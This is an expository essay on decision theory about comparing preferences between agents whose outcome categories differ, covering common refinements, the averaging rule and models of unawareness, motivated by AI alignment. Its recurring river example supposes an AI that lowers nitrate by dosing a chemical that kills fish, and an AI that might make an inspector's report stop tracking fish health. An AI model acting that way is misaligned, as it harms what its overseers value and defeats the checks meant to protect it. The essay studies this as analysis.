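# Comparing preferences between agents that divide the world into different outcome categories

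## Why two utility functions over different categories cannot be compared directly

Decision theory describes what an agent wants by its preferences over outcomes, the possible results that matter to it. An agent is anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person but sometimes a firm or an AI system. If two agents rank the same list of outcomes, we can compare their rankings directly to see whether they want the same things, but often their lists differ. For example, an angler sorts the possible conditions of a river by how the fish are doing, while a chemist sorts them by what is in the water. A ranking of the angler's conditions does not by itself rank the chemist's.

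The problem matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want them to, because a system that learns its own model of the world may form categories that no person uses. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can align their values. The obstacle already appears in the mathematics of preference, so it is not specific to machines.

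### What the numbers in a utility function mean

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Such a function exists for any finite list of outcomes if the agent's preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A). If only the ranking is known, the numbers represent only the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two gambles. The first gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the second gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

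John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, following an idea of Frank Ramsey's, used preferences over gambles to get numbers that can sensibly be averaged. For example, someone might like a holiday in Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least. We can offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they like the lottery exactly as much as Bangkok for certain. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Setting Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1 puts Bangkok at 3/4, since 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4. If the first function is u, the second is 4u + 1, and both rank every gamble the same way.

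If u represents an agent's preferences over gambles, then so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Adding b shifts the expected utility of every gamble by the same amount, and multiplying by a scales all the gaps between gambles by the same factor, so neither changes how the gambles are ranked. The zero and the unit of a utility function are therefore arbitrary, as on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. But the agent's indifference fixes the ratios between gaps, which is why Bangkok sits at three quarters of the distance on either utility scale.

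So when two agents assign the same number to an outcome, that alone does not show that they value it equally. Two travellers may both rank the three cities as above, and both be indifferent at a chance of 3/4, even though Cardiff would delight one of them and is only the least bad of three dull options for the other. Their utility functions do not record this difference. Saying that two agents have the same values therefore ordinarily means only that they rank the same outcomes in the same order. In a stricter sense, it means that they also rank all gambles over those outcomes in the same order, which requires v = a·u + b, where u and v are the two utility functions and a > 0.

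That equation has to hold for every outcome, so u and v must take the same inputs. If one function takes the angler's conditions and the other takes the chemist's, the equation has no truth value until someone specifies how to match the inputs.

Experimenters can impose a common list of outcomes on the agents they compare. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which studies the value systems of large language models, measures preferences mainly by asking a model which of two outcomes it prefers. Every model then ranks the same sentences, but the rankings do not show whether the model and the experimenter would count the same situations as instances of a given sentence.

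### States, outcome categories and ontologies

A state is one fully specified way the world might be. An *outcome category* is a set of possible states that an agent treats as one outcome, and a *partition* divides all the possible states into categories so that each state belongs to exactly one. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes Π(ω) for the category of the partition Π that contains the state ω. A partition Π′ is *finer* than Π, or refines it, when Π′(ω) lies inside Π(ω) for every state ω, and Π is then *coarser* than Π′.

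The definition of refinement is stricter than the ordinary use of "finer". One can split rainy days into two categories by whether one goes to the beach, or into far more by the millimetres of rain per hour. The rainfall categories still do not refine the beach categories, because one might either go to the beach or stay at home in a drizzle of one millimetre an hour.

Economists mostly use partitions to describe what an agent knows. The agent learns which category contains the true state, but not which state it is. Here a partition describes what an agent treats as one outcome, which may group together states that the agent can tell apart but does not care to distinguish. In Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, published in 1954, indifference is the only good reason to group states together, because his axioms are plausible only if each outcome specifies everything that matters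 to the agent. If lemonade is better on hot days than on cold ones, then "I drink lemonade this weekend" is too coarse, and the modeller must divide it according to the weather. Real agents also group states together because they have never thought of a distinction between them. A category's utility does not show whether the agent is indifferent to a distinction or has never considered it, and this causes a problem when another agent uses that distinction to divide the category.

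An agent's *ontology* is the set of states, objects and concepts it uses to model the world. Much of it consists of *latent variables*, quantities that the agent does not observe directly but that explain what it does observe. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats human values as functions of latent variables and gives trees and rocks as examples of such variables. A person's eye registers only light, from which the mind infers a tree. The health of a fish population is also latent, and an inspector infers it from catches, water samples and dead fish on the bank.

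### The river example

Suppose a human and an AI look after the same river. The human sorts the river's possible states into "fish healthy" (H1), with utility 1, and "fish dying" (H2), with utility 0. The AI sorts them into "nitrate low" (A1), with utility 1, and "nitrate high" (A2), with utility 0. In the river's usual condition, the four combinations of these categories have the following (invented) probabilities.

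| Usual conditions | A1: nitrate low | A2: nitrate high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: fish healthy | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| H2: fish dying | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The AI then starts to act on its preference by dosing the river with a chemical that lowers the nitrate but harms fish. The probabilities change as follows:

| After the AI optimises nitrate | A1: nitrate low | A2: nitrate high | Total |
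|---|---|---|---|
| H1: fish healthy | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| H2: fish dying | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Both agents keep their categories and their utilities throughout. Only the probabilities differ between the tables.

With only two outcomes, assigning a utility of 1 to the good case and 0 to the bad one is just a choice of zero and unit, and it can be done for any agent that prefers either outcome to the other. Two agents with these same numbers therefore don't necessarily agree. The human's function records only that H1 is preferred to H2, and the AI's only that A1 is preferred to A2. The functions are identical if H1 is matched with A1 and H2 with A2, but exactly opposed if the matching is reversed. Nothing in either utility function supports one matching over the other. Anyone who finds the first matching obvious is relying on the knowledge that low nitrate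 and healthy fish tend to go together in rivers, which belongs to the probabilities.

The states in a decision model may be all the logically possible ones, those the modeller recognises, or those the decision-maker recognises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours the decision-maker's own list when the aim is to describe that agent's reasoning. In the river example, the four combinations are the modeller's list. The human may never have thought about nitrate, and the AI may have no concept of a fish.

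### Refining, crossing and unshared states

The difficulty of matching two sets of categories depends on how they relate to each other. In the easiest case, one partition refines the other. Suppose a different AI sorts the river's states into "fish healthy", "fish diseased" and "fish starving", and the human's "fish dying" covers exactly the last two. The AI's category for a state then always determines the human's, so one can rewrite the human's utility function over the AI's three categories by looking up the human's utility for each. This lookup fails in the other direction. If the AI gives disease a utility of 0.4 and starvation 0, its utility function has no single number to compare with the human's 0 for "fish dying".

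Partitions cross when neither refines the other, as in the river example. "Fish healthy" contains states with low nitrate and states with high nitrate, and "nitrate low" contains states with healthy fish and states with dying fish, so lookup fails in both directions. Liang gives an example with the same structure: four equally likely states, which one agent groups as {1, 2} and {3, 4} and the other as {1, 3} and {2, 4}. If the river's states are numbered in the order H1A1, H1A2, H2A1, H2A2, these groupings are the human's and the AI's, and {1, 4} is the event that their verdicts coincide, either both good or both bad. Someone who knows both categories can tell whether this event has occurred, but an agent that knows only its own category gives it a probability of 1/2, whichever category that is, and so cannot tell whether the other agent would share its verdict.

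Crossing can also be confined to part of the world. In another of Liang's examples, one agent has the categories {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and the other has {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Both agents have the category {6}, and the second agent's {1, 2} and {5} each fit inside one of the first agent's categories. Only {3, 4} is split between two of them. Two agents' preferences may therefore be fully comparable in one region of possibilities but not in the region next to it.

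Refining and crossing both require a set of states that the two partitions divide, and sometimes there is no agreed set. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent with a classical model of physics whose goal is to hold some region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace its model with a quantum one, in which atoms are not clearly delimited objects and may not appear at all. The new model no longer supplies the inputs to the old utility function, and one cannot intersect the old categories with the new because they are not sets of the same things. A physicist could propose a correspondence between the models, but would have to construct and defend it, whereas in the river example an outsider can simply write down the four combinations.

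### Differences of category, belief and value

Agents with different categories may seem to disagree about facts or want different things when they do neither. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use separate mathematical objects for the categories, beliefs and preferences of a person judging an AI's behaviour. The person's ontology is a function that maps a course of events to the strength with which each of the person's features is present in it. The person's feature belief maps an observation, such as a video, to the strengths the person believes are present. A reward object weights each feature by how much the person likes it. The true worth of a course of events is the sum of each feature's actual strength times its weight, and the person's judgement of an observation is the same sum with believed strengths in place of actual ones.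 An outcome category can be treated as a feature whose strength is 1 when the state is in the category and 0 otherwise.

Agents that divide outcomes into different categories describe those outcomes by different features. Rane and colleagues note that young children who watch the same amount of liquid being poured into a squat glass and a tall one think the tall glass contains more, because they lack the adult concept of volume. A child and an adult who both want to share juice fairly may still disagree about what a fair share is.

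Agents with different beliefs can still judge outcomes by the same features. Lang and Forré cite an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding the ball. A better-informed observer would have had the same concept of grasping and the same goal for the hand, and a second camera would have ended the disagreement.

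Two agents can use the same categories and have the same information, yet still value an outcome differently. For example, an angler and a warden who is clearing the river of an invasive species can agree on what counts as a dying fish and on how many are dying, but the angler will be sorry and the warden pleased.

Behaviour alone does not always show which difference is responsible. Approval of the misplaced robot hand fits a person who values grasping and misreads the video equally as well as a person who reads the video correctly and likes hands to hover in front of balls. Savage proved that preferences can separate belief from value. If an agent satisfies his axioms, its preferences determine a single probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. But the agent must have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including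 an act that yields "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory removes this requirement by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, or sets of possible worlds, so it accommodates outcome categories more naturally. However, the probability function is no longer unique, and the same preference ordering can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more probable. Both theories also use a set of states or propositions that the modeller has already fixed, so under either theory, preferences alone cannot reveal that the modeller has divided the world differently from the agent.

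## Building a common refinement of two sets of categories

When two agents' categories partition the same set of states, a standard construction gives their utility functions the same inputs. We intersect every category of one agent with every category of the other and discard the empty intersections. The remaining intersections are the cells of a new partition. Each cell lies inside exactly one category of each agent, so we can assign it, for each agent, the utility of the category that contains it. Carrying the utilities over is more contentious than the routine step of forming the intersections, because it assumes something about what the agents want that their original preferences may not support.

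### The refinement and the coarsening

Write Π_H for the human's partition and Π_A for the AI's. Their *common refinement*, or join, is

Π_H ∨ Π_A = {H ∩ A : H ∈ Π_H, A ∈ Π_A, H ∩ A ≠ ∅}.

The nonempty intersections H ∩ A, where H is a cell of one partition and A is a cell of the other, form a partition that refines both, since each intersection lies inside H and inside A. It is the coarsest such partition, because any cell of a partition that refines both must lie inside some H and some A, and therefore inside their intersection.

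The *common coarsening*, or meet, written Π_H ∧ Π_A, is the finest partition whose cells are unions of categories for both agents. Each cell starts as a single category and grows by adding every category of either agent that overlaps it, until nothing new overlaps. Any category left over starts the next cell. Crescenzi (2022), in *Learning to agree over large state spaces*, notes that the partitions of a set form a complete lattice, so any collection of them has both a join and a meet. A common coarsening therefore always exists for any number of agents that share a set of states.

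*Universal Decision Models* (Mahadevan, 2021) works through an example with nine states. One agent groups them as {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}, and the other as {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Five of the nine possible intersections are nonempty, and these make up the refinement: {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9}. The coarsening is a single cell containing all nine states, because a chain of overlapping categories runs from state 1 to state 9.

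The river example works the same way. The refinement has four cells, H1A1, H1A2, H2A1 and H2A2, which are the entries of the probability tables. In the coarsening, H1 overlaps both A1 and A2, and A1 also overlaps H2, so all four merge into one cell. The human and the AI therefore share no distinctions on which to compare their preferences. If the categories represent what each agent can observe, the coarsening also limits their common knowledge. An event is common knowledge at a state only if it contains the whole cell of the coarsening that includes that state. Here that cell covers every state, so the only event that can be common knowledge is that the river is in some state.

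Neither definition accounts for probability, which makes the coarsening fragile. If healthy fish always went with low nitrate and dying fish with high nitrate, H1A2 and H2A1 would be empty, and the coarsening would have two cells that exactly match both agents' categories. A single state in which fish thrive despite high nitrate, however improbable, would merge those cells. Liang's six-state example has a slightly finer coarsening, {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and {6}, because both agents can tell state 6 from the rest. But when agents form their categories independently, some exceptions will usually link those categories, so the refinement is more useful for comparing the agents' preferences.

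### The constant extension

The simplest way to carry a utility function over to the refinement is the *constant extension*, which gives every part of a split category the utility that the whole category had. If u_H and u_A are the original functions, the extended ones assign u_H(H) and u_A(A) to the cell H ∩ A. For the river this gives:

| Cell | Human's utility | AI's utility | Usual probability | Probability after the AI optimises |
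|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1A1: healthy fish, low nitrate | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| H1A2: healthy fish, high nitrate | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| H2A1: dying fish, low nitrate | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| H2A2: dying fish, high nitrate | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.08 |

The two functions now have the same inputs, so we can tell whether the agents agree. Both rank H1A1 among the best cells and H2A2 among the worst. The human prefers H1A2 to H2A1, and the AI has the opposite preference. In each of the remaining four pairs of cells, one agent has a preference and the other is indifferent. The two functions differ by more than a choice of zero and unit, so the agents do not have the same values in the strict sense.

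The conflicting cells hold 10% of the probability in the river's usual condition and 76% after the AI has optimised nitrate. Someone who compared the two verdicts before the optimisation would find that they agreed nine times in ten. Any distance between the utility functions that weights the cells by probability will also depend on the river's condition.

The change happens because the AI is indifferent between outcomes within each of its own categories. Its expected utility is the probability of low nitrate, which rises from 0.50 to 0.80. That figure would still be 0.80 if every low-nitrate state had healthy fish, or if none did. The drop in the share of low-nitrate states with healthy fish from 90% to 20% therefore doesn't reduce the AI's expected utility, but the human's falls from 0.50 to 0.28. For the AI, a dose that killed every fish and raised the probability of low nitrate to 0.801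 would be a further improvement. An optimiser can destroy something it doesn't dislike if its categories don't record that thing and an action that serves its goal uses it up. The same is true of a human who optimises for fish and has no interest in nitrate.

All this assumes the indifference is real. The constant extension accurately describes an AI whose designers made a nitrate reading its entire goal. It is much less plausible for a person who has never heard of nitrate and may care about it a great deal after learning that a village drinks from the river.

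Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, formally models agents in this second position. Each of the agent's outcomes is a set of finer, objective outcomes, although the agent may think of it as indivisible, as one may think of "having close friends" without imagining the many ways of having them. When the agent's awareness changes, Dietrich's rule requires only that outcomes that stay the same keep their old utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit. If an outcome splits, the rule does not constrain the utilities of its parts. In the river example, each agent's distinction splits both of the other's categories, so no outcome stays the same and the rule does not constrain any of the new utilities.

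Dietrich also describes an agent who thinks only in terms of being rich or poor, and who faces an act that may make him sick in cold weather. His outcomes don't include health, though he would presumably care about it if he considered it. Dietrich counts this omission as one way an agent's concepts can be irrational. The constant extension would represent him as indifferent to his own health.

The usual consistency condition on choice doesn't support the constant extension either. Crescenzi assumes a version of the sure-thing principle. If an agent would give the same answer whichever of several mutually exclusive events it learned had occurred, it must also give that answer on learning that one of them had occurred, without learning which. This principle infers the answer for the whole from the answers for its parts, while the constant extension makes the reverse inference.

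### Leaving the split parts unranked

A more cautious method assigns each agent the set of all utility functions over the cells that respect the agent's preferences over its original categories. These functions are called the agent's *admissible* extensions. A comparison between cells counts only if it holds under all of them, so the agent's ranking of the cells is incomplete wherever they disagree.

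How many of the constant extension's results still hold depends on what "respects" means. If every part of a better category must be better than every part of a worse one, both agents still rank H1A1 above H2A2 and still have opposite preferences between H1A2 and H2A1, so neither result needed the constant extension. In each of the other four pairs, one agent has a definite preference and the other's preference is unknown, whereas under the constant extension the other agent was indifferent. The averaging rule is a weaker requirement, under which a category's utility is the probability-weighted average of its parts' utilities. A good category can then contain some terrible parts, so the rule doesn't settle any comparison between two single cells.

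The cautious method has more trouble with gambles. Under the constant extension, the human prefers the river's usual condition to the dosed river. But dosing raises the probability of H1A2 from 0.05 to 0.12, and nothing so far limits the utility an admissible function can assign to healthy fish in nitrate-rich water. If the four cells have utilities 1, 100, 0 and 0, in the order of the table, the dosed river has an expected utility of 12.16 and the usual one only 5.45. The cautious method therefore discards the human's objection to the dosing, since it does not hold under every admissible extension.

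To recover it, we have to limit how far the parts of a category can differ from the whole. Let s be the largest difference we allow, on the scale where healthy and dying fish are one unit apart. The human then prefers the river's usual condition to the dosed river by at least 0.22 − 1.32s, where 0.22 is the advantage under the constant extension and 1.32 is the sum of the absolute changes in the four probabilities. This is positive if s is less than 1/6. By the same calculation, the AI's preference for dosing holds if s is less than about 0.23. So if nitrate matters to the human less than one sixth as much as the fish do, and fish matter similarly little to the AI, the two certainly disagree about the dosing. But the bound on s has to come from information other than the agents' preferences over their original categories.

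Economists have studied how to combine partial rankings of this kind. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces the work from John Harsanyi's 1955 theory of preference aggregation to papers by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, who allow each agent to have incomplete preferences that correspond to several utility functions. They study the consequences of the Pareto principle, under which a group prefers one option to another whenever all its members do. If the human and the AI rank the cells as above, with every part of a better category above every part of a worse one, the principle ranks only one pair of cells for the group, placing H1A1 above H2A2.

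### What the construction requires

If one agent has m categories and the other has n, the refinement has at most m × n cells. That is manageable for two small partitions, but categories usually come from combinations of concepts. Twenty independent yes-or-no concepts divide the states into 2^20 categories, or about a million. If the other agent has twenty more concepts, independent of these, the refinement has 2^40 cells, or about 1.1 trillion. A person judging one cell per second would need about 35,000 years to judge them all.

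The constant extension avoids most of this work because it uses only the m + n utilities the agents already had. The number of cells becomes a problem when each cell needs something new, such as a probability or a considered judgement of how good it is. The constant extension therefore saves the most work when there are too many cells for anyone to check its assumption in each one. Overlap between the agents' concepts also reduces the work, since it leaves many of the intersections empty.

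Someone must also be able to tell which cell a state lies in, which means applying both agents' categories to the same state. An inspector who counts fish and tests the water on the same visit can do this. Separate records of fish and of nitrate are much less useful. In the river's usual condition, they would show healthy fish half the time and low nitrate half the time, but the two verdicts could still coincide always or never. After the dosing, the totals of 0.28 and 0.80 only narrow the probability of conflict to between 0.52 and 0.92.

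Finally, a common refinement requires a shared set of states, which someone has to choose. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) observes that the state space representing a given choice problem is not unique. The choice determines which intersections are empty. A modeller who believed that fish cannot survive high nitrate would leave out H1A2. The human and the AI would not have opposite preferences over any two of the three remaining cells, so the modeller's belief about fish would have removed part of the conflict.

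### Agents who lack each other's distinctions

A partition cannot show whether an agent lacks a distinction or is merely indifferent to it, so some theorists model the lack directly, as unawareness. Holliday's *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) distinguishes unawareness from uncertainty. An uncertain agent can conceive of an event but does not know whether it has occurred, while an unaware agent cannot conceive of it. Ordinary state-space models handle uncertainty well but not unawareness. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved that, given some basic conditions on unawareness, an agent in such a model who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

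Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, avoid this result by using several state spaces, ordered by how rich a vocabulary each one has. The river example would have four spaces, and the states of the richest would be the four cells of the refinement. Below it are a space that describes only the fish and a space that describes only the nitrate. At the bottom is a space with a single state, which corresponds to the common coarsening. Projections map each state in a richer space to a less detailed state in a poorer one, so H1A2 becomes "fish healthy" in the human's space and "nitrate high" in the AI's. An agent considers possible only states in a space whose vocabulary it has. In the AI's space, "fish healthy" is neither true nor false, because the states there don't include any information about fish.

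One of their examples shows how such agents can reach a deal because each lacks a distinction the other makes. The owner of a firm worth 100 talers knows that a lawsuit might reduce its value by 10, but is unaware that an innovation might raise it by 10. A potential buyer is aware of the possible innovation but not of the lawsuit. The owner thinks the firm is worth 90 or 100, and the buyer thinks it is worth 100 or 110, so both strictly prefer to trade at 100. Neither is suspicious that the other wants to trade, because each thinks the other is unaware of both possibilities and values the firm at exactly 100. It is common knowledge that both are willing to trade, yet each expects to gain while the other only breaks even. This combination is impossible in a standard model, where both agents reason about the same states and are never certain of anything false. If they had used the common refinement,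 which includes both the lawsuit and the innovation, they would have seen that they were betting on different things.

Holliday's own model needs only one space, made up of partial descriptions of the world. An agent is aware of an event if it can divide any possibility it is aware of into a version where the event occurs and a version where it does not. Since awareness depends on the event and not on the words for it, two agents share a distinction if they divide the possibilities in the same way, even if they use different sentences to do so.

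An agent can sometimes refer to a distinction indirectly when it lacks the concepts to draw it. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) consider a buyer who wants a quantum computer with one technical property and not another, but cannot state the difference. If the buyer were only uncertain which property the machine had, they could write a contract that depended on it. Without the concepts, they cannot write that clause. But if the buyer knows that a particular company's machines are the unwanted kind, a contract can exclude that kind by allowing returns of any machine of that company's type. In the river example, an AI with no concept of fish could similarly accept a limit such as "do nothing that makes the inspector's report worse". This would protect the fish only while the report tracked their health, and an optimiser might cause it to stop doing so.

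### Bargaining and pooling

Another approach is to tell the agent about the new distinction and ask for the missing utilities instead of filling them in. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) builds a procedure for collective decisions on this idea. In its example, two contractors bid for a project that involves three items. One is aware of items a and b, and puts their costs at 23 and 41. The other is aware of b and c, and puts their costs at 38 and 29. Their totals, 64 and 67, are not directly comparable because they cover different work. A mediator combines the items into the full list {a, b, c}, the join of what the contractors are aware of, and announces it to both. Each must then extend the earlier bid without changing the costs already in it. The first contractor might price item c at 16, for a new total of 80. This repeats until nobody has anything to add,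 and the mediator then picks the outcome with the greatest total value to the participants.

People may prefer to hide a distinction, and the other side cannot ask about a possibility it has never thought of. In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) give the example of a builder who remarks that digging near the railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded wartime bomb. The remark carries no information because it rules nothing out, but it makes the client aware of a cost to ask about. Their proposed procedure pays a participant who alone brings the group up to its final level of awareness. This payment makes honest and complete reporting in each participant's interest, partly because an agent can hide concepts but cannot fake awareness of ones it lacks.

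The result depends on each participant's utility being linear in money, which provides a common unit that two utility functions alone lack. It also assumes that an agent who hears of a distinction can immediately apply it and say what it is worth. That assumption is reasonable for contractors and construction costs, but doubtful for a person told about a category that an AI has formed from patterns no human has noticed.

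Beliefs raise the same problem as preferences. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, notes how little anyone has written about combining the probabilities of people who have considered different propositions. Pettigrew uses possible worlds that are just fine-grained enough to settle every proposition anyone has considered, which amounts to a common refinement. Sometimes a person's stated probabilities determine the missing ones. For example, if someone assigns 0.2 and 0.6 to two of three exclusive and exhaustive possibilities, the third must have probability 0.2, and pooling should treat that figure as if the person had stated it. When the stated probabilities don't determine the missing ones, Pettigrew recommends filling them in the least opinionated way, the one with maximum entropy, before averaging or otherwise combining the results. The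 purpose is to attribute a view to a group, such as scientists who wrote a paper together, without attributing to its members opinions they don't hold.

In the river example, the least opinionated completion splits the human's probability for healthy fish equally between low and high nitrate, and the AI's probability for low nitrate equally between healthy and dying fish. Neither agent has any information about how fish health and nitrate are related, so averaging the two completions gives the conflicting cells a probability of 0.5 both before the dosing, when the true probability is 0.10, and after it, when it is 0.76.

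## Assigning values when a category is split or merged

To compare two agents on a common refinement, we need each agent's values for the parts of its own categories. To compare them on one agent's categories, we must then combine the other agent's values for the parts into values for those categories. Decision theory has a well-supported rule for combining the values of parts, but the rule does not determine the parts' values from the value of the whole.

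### Small worlds, grand worlds and the averaging rule

Savage used the term *small world* for a decision problem with coarse outcomes, and *grand world* for one whose outcomes specify everything the agent cares about. In a small world, receiving a million dollars can be a single outcome. In the grand world it is a gamble, because the recipient may still fall ill, lose the money in a lawsuit or do far better than expected (Thoma and Weisberg 2017, *Risk writ large*). The human's categories "fish healthy" and "fish dying" also form a small world, and the four cells of the common refinement form a slightly larger one.

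Nobody can list every outcome in a grand world, so real calculations use small worlds and need utilities for coarse outcomes. Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the central theorem, gets them from the averaging rule:

U(A) = Σ P(B | A) × U(A and B).

Here the propositions B divide A into parts, P(B | A) is the probability of B given A, and the sum runs over all the parts. A category's utility therefore cannot be higher than that of its best part or lower than that of its worst.

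The rule makes expected utility *partition invariant*, which means that coarse and fine descriptions of the same gamble give it the same value. For the coarse description, we multiply each category's utility U(A) by its probability P(A) and add the results. If we replace U(A) with the sum above, each part's utility is multiplied by P(A) × P(B | A), which is the probability of that part, so the total is the expected utility over the parts.

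*Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) argues that every reasonable theory of rational choice must be partition invariant. Without this property, an option could come out best under a coarse description of a situation but not under a more detailed one. An agent would then have to describe the world in full detail before it could trust any recommendation.

### A theory without partition invariance

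Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory gives up partition invariance to allow for caution about risk. It starts with the utility of a gamble's worst outcome, then adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², the agent gives less weight to possible gains.

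Thoma and Weisberg show how merging outcomes changes the value of a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. Merging the two worse outcomes produces an even gamble between 0 and 1, which has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² = 1/4. The whole gamble then gives 1/4 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so its value falls to 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9. Ordinary expected utility is 1 under both descriptions.

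Buchak accepts this and restricts the theory to grand-world outcomes. Thoma and Weisberg argue that the restriction undermines one of the theory's main attractions, its treatment of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, and many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Having both preferences violates expected utility theory. Buchak's theory allows both if nothing, one million and five million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, since the certain million then scores 1 and the first gamble 0.9901. But when Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of ways the winner's life might go, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the gamble scored higher, at 0.900 against 0.887 for the million. They could recover the usual preferences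 only by making the spread implausibly small and the risk function extreme or oddly specific.

One possible reply, taken from Edward McClennen, is that agents may decide for themselves where to stop describing outcomes. An agent's categories would then be part of what it values, and refining them for a comparison could misrepresent its preferences. If either of two agents evaluates gambles this way, their agreement about a gamble can depend on how finely it is described. The averaging rule avoids this problem but makes agreement depend on probabilities.

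### The river ranking reverses

We can use the averaging rule to calculate the human's utility for each of the AI's categories. Under the constant extension, the human values cells with healthy fish at 1 and cells with dying fish at 0, so the human's utility for low nitrate is the probability of healthy fish given low nitrate.

In the river's usual condition, the human's value for low nitrate (A1) is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and for high nitrate (A2) is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, so the human ranks the two categories as the AI does. They also agree in the strict sense, because the human's function is 0.8u + 0.1, where u is the AI's. After the AI optimises nitrate, the human's value for low nitrate is 0.16/0.80 = 0.2 and for high nitrate is 0.12/0.20 = 0.6. The human's function is now −0.4u + 0.6, so the human ranks every gamble over the two categories in the opposite order from the AI.

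Neither agent's preferences over its own categories have changed. Agreement by averaging depends on a probability distribution, which the agents' own actions can change. In an example where each agent has two categories, the agents agree when P(H1A1) × P(H2A2) is greater than P(H1A2) × P(H2A1), meaning that healthy fish and low nitrate tend to occur together. The products are 0.2025 and 0.0025 before the dosing, and 0.0128 and 0.0768 after it, so the condition holds before the dosing and fails afterward. The condition treats the two agents symmetrically, so expressing the AI's utilities on the human's categories gives the same result.

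The averaged utilities can badly mislead someone who uses them to predict an action's effect. The AI raises the probability of low nitrate to 0.80. Under the original values of 0.9 and 0.1, the human's expected utility should rise from 0.50 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, but it falls to 0.28 because the chemical changes how often fish are healthy when nitrate is low.

This is related to a familiar objection to Jeffrey's theory, that it rates acts by the evidence they provide instead of by their effects. In the usual river, learning that nitrate is low is good news about the fish, but lowering the nitrate might not help them. "Causal" decision theories evaluate acts by their effects, though Joyce argues that even these theories need Jeffrey's account as their basic analysis of rational desire. Here, the value 0.9 measures how much the human would welcome low nitrate as news, not how good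 it would be for the AI to bring it about by dosing.

The assigned values also depend on whose probabilities we use. A human who doesn't know about the dosing will still value low nitrate at 0.9 and welcome the AI's readings. If the human thinks there is an even chance that the AI has dosed the river, low nitrate is worth about 0.47 and high nitrate about 0.24. The ranking reverses only when the human's probability of dosing exceeds about 0.71. Two agents can therefore appear to agree under the human's probabilities well after they have stopped agreeing under the river's true probabilities.

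### Many splits fit the same value

So far we have valued the cells with the constant extension, which the averaging rule permits but does not require. In the usual river, when fish are healthy, nitrate is low with probability 90%. If healthy fish are worth x with low nitrate and y with high nitrate, the rule requires only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 1. The values (1, 1) satisfy this equation, and so do (10/9, 0) and (0, 10). The value of the rarer part can vary more, since a change of 1 in x can offset a change of 9 in y.

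The same is true of "fish dying". The four cells have four utilities, and the human's original preferences supply only two equations. Even if we set both parts of "fish dying" at 0, the three splits give very different results:

| Human's values for healthy fish (low nitrate, high nitrate) | Usual values of A1 and A2 | Values of A1 and A2 after dosing | Expected utility after dosing |
|---|---|---|---|
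| 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.28 |
| 10/9, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.22, 0 | 0.18 |
| 0, 10 | 0, 1 | 0, 6 | 1.20 |

The human's expected utility in the usual river is 0.50 in all three cases. In the first case, the human's ranking of the nitrate categories starts the same as the AI's and then reverses. The human's ranking matches the AI's throughout in the second case and is opposed to it throughout in the third. The human wants the AI to dose the river only in the third case. The pattern in the first case holds only if healthy fish in nitrate-rich water are worth between about 0.36 and 5, which is a wide range.

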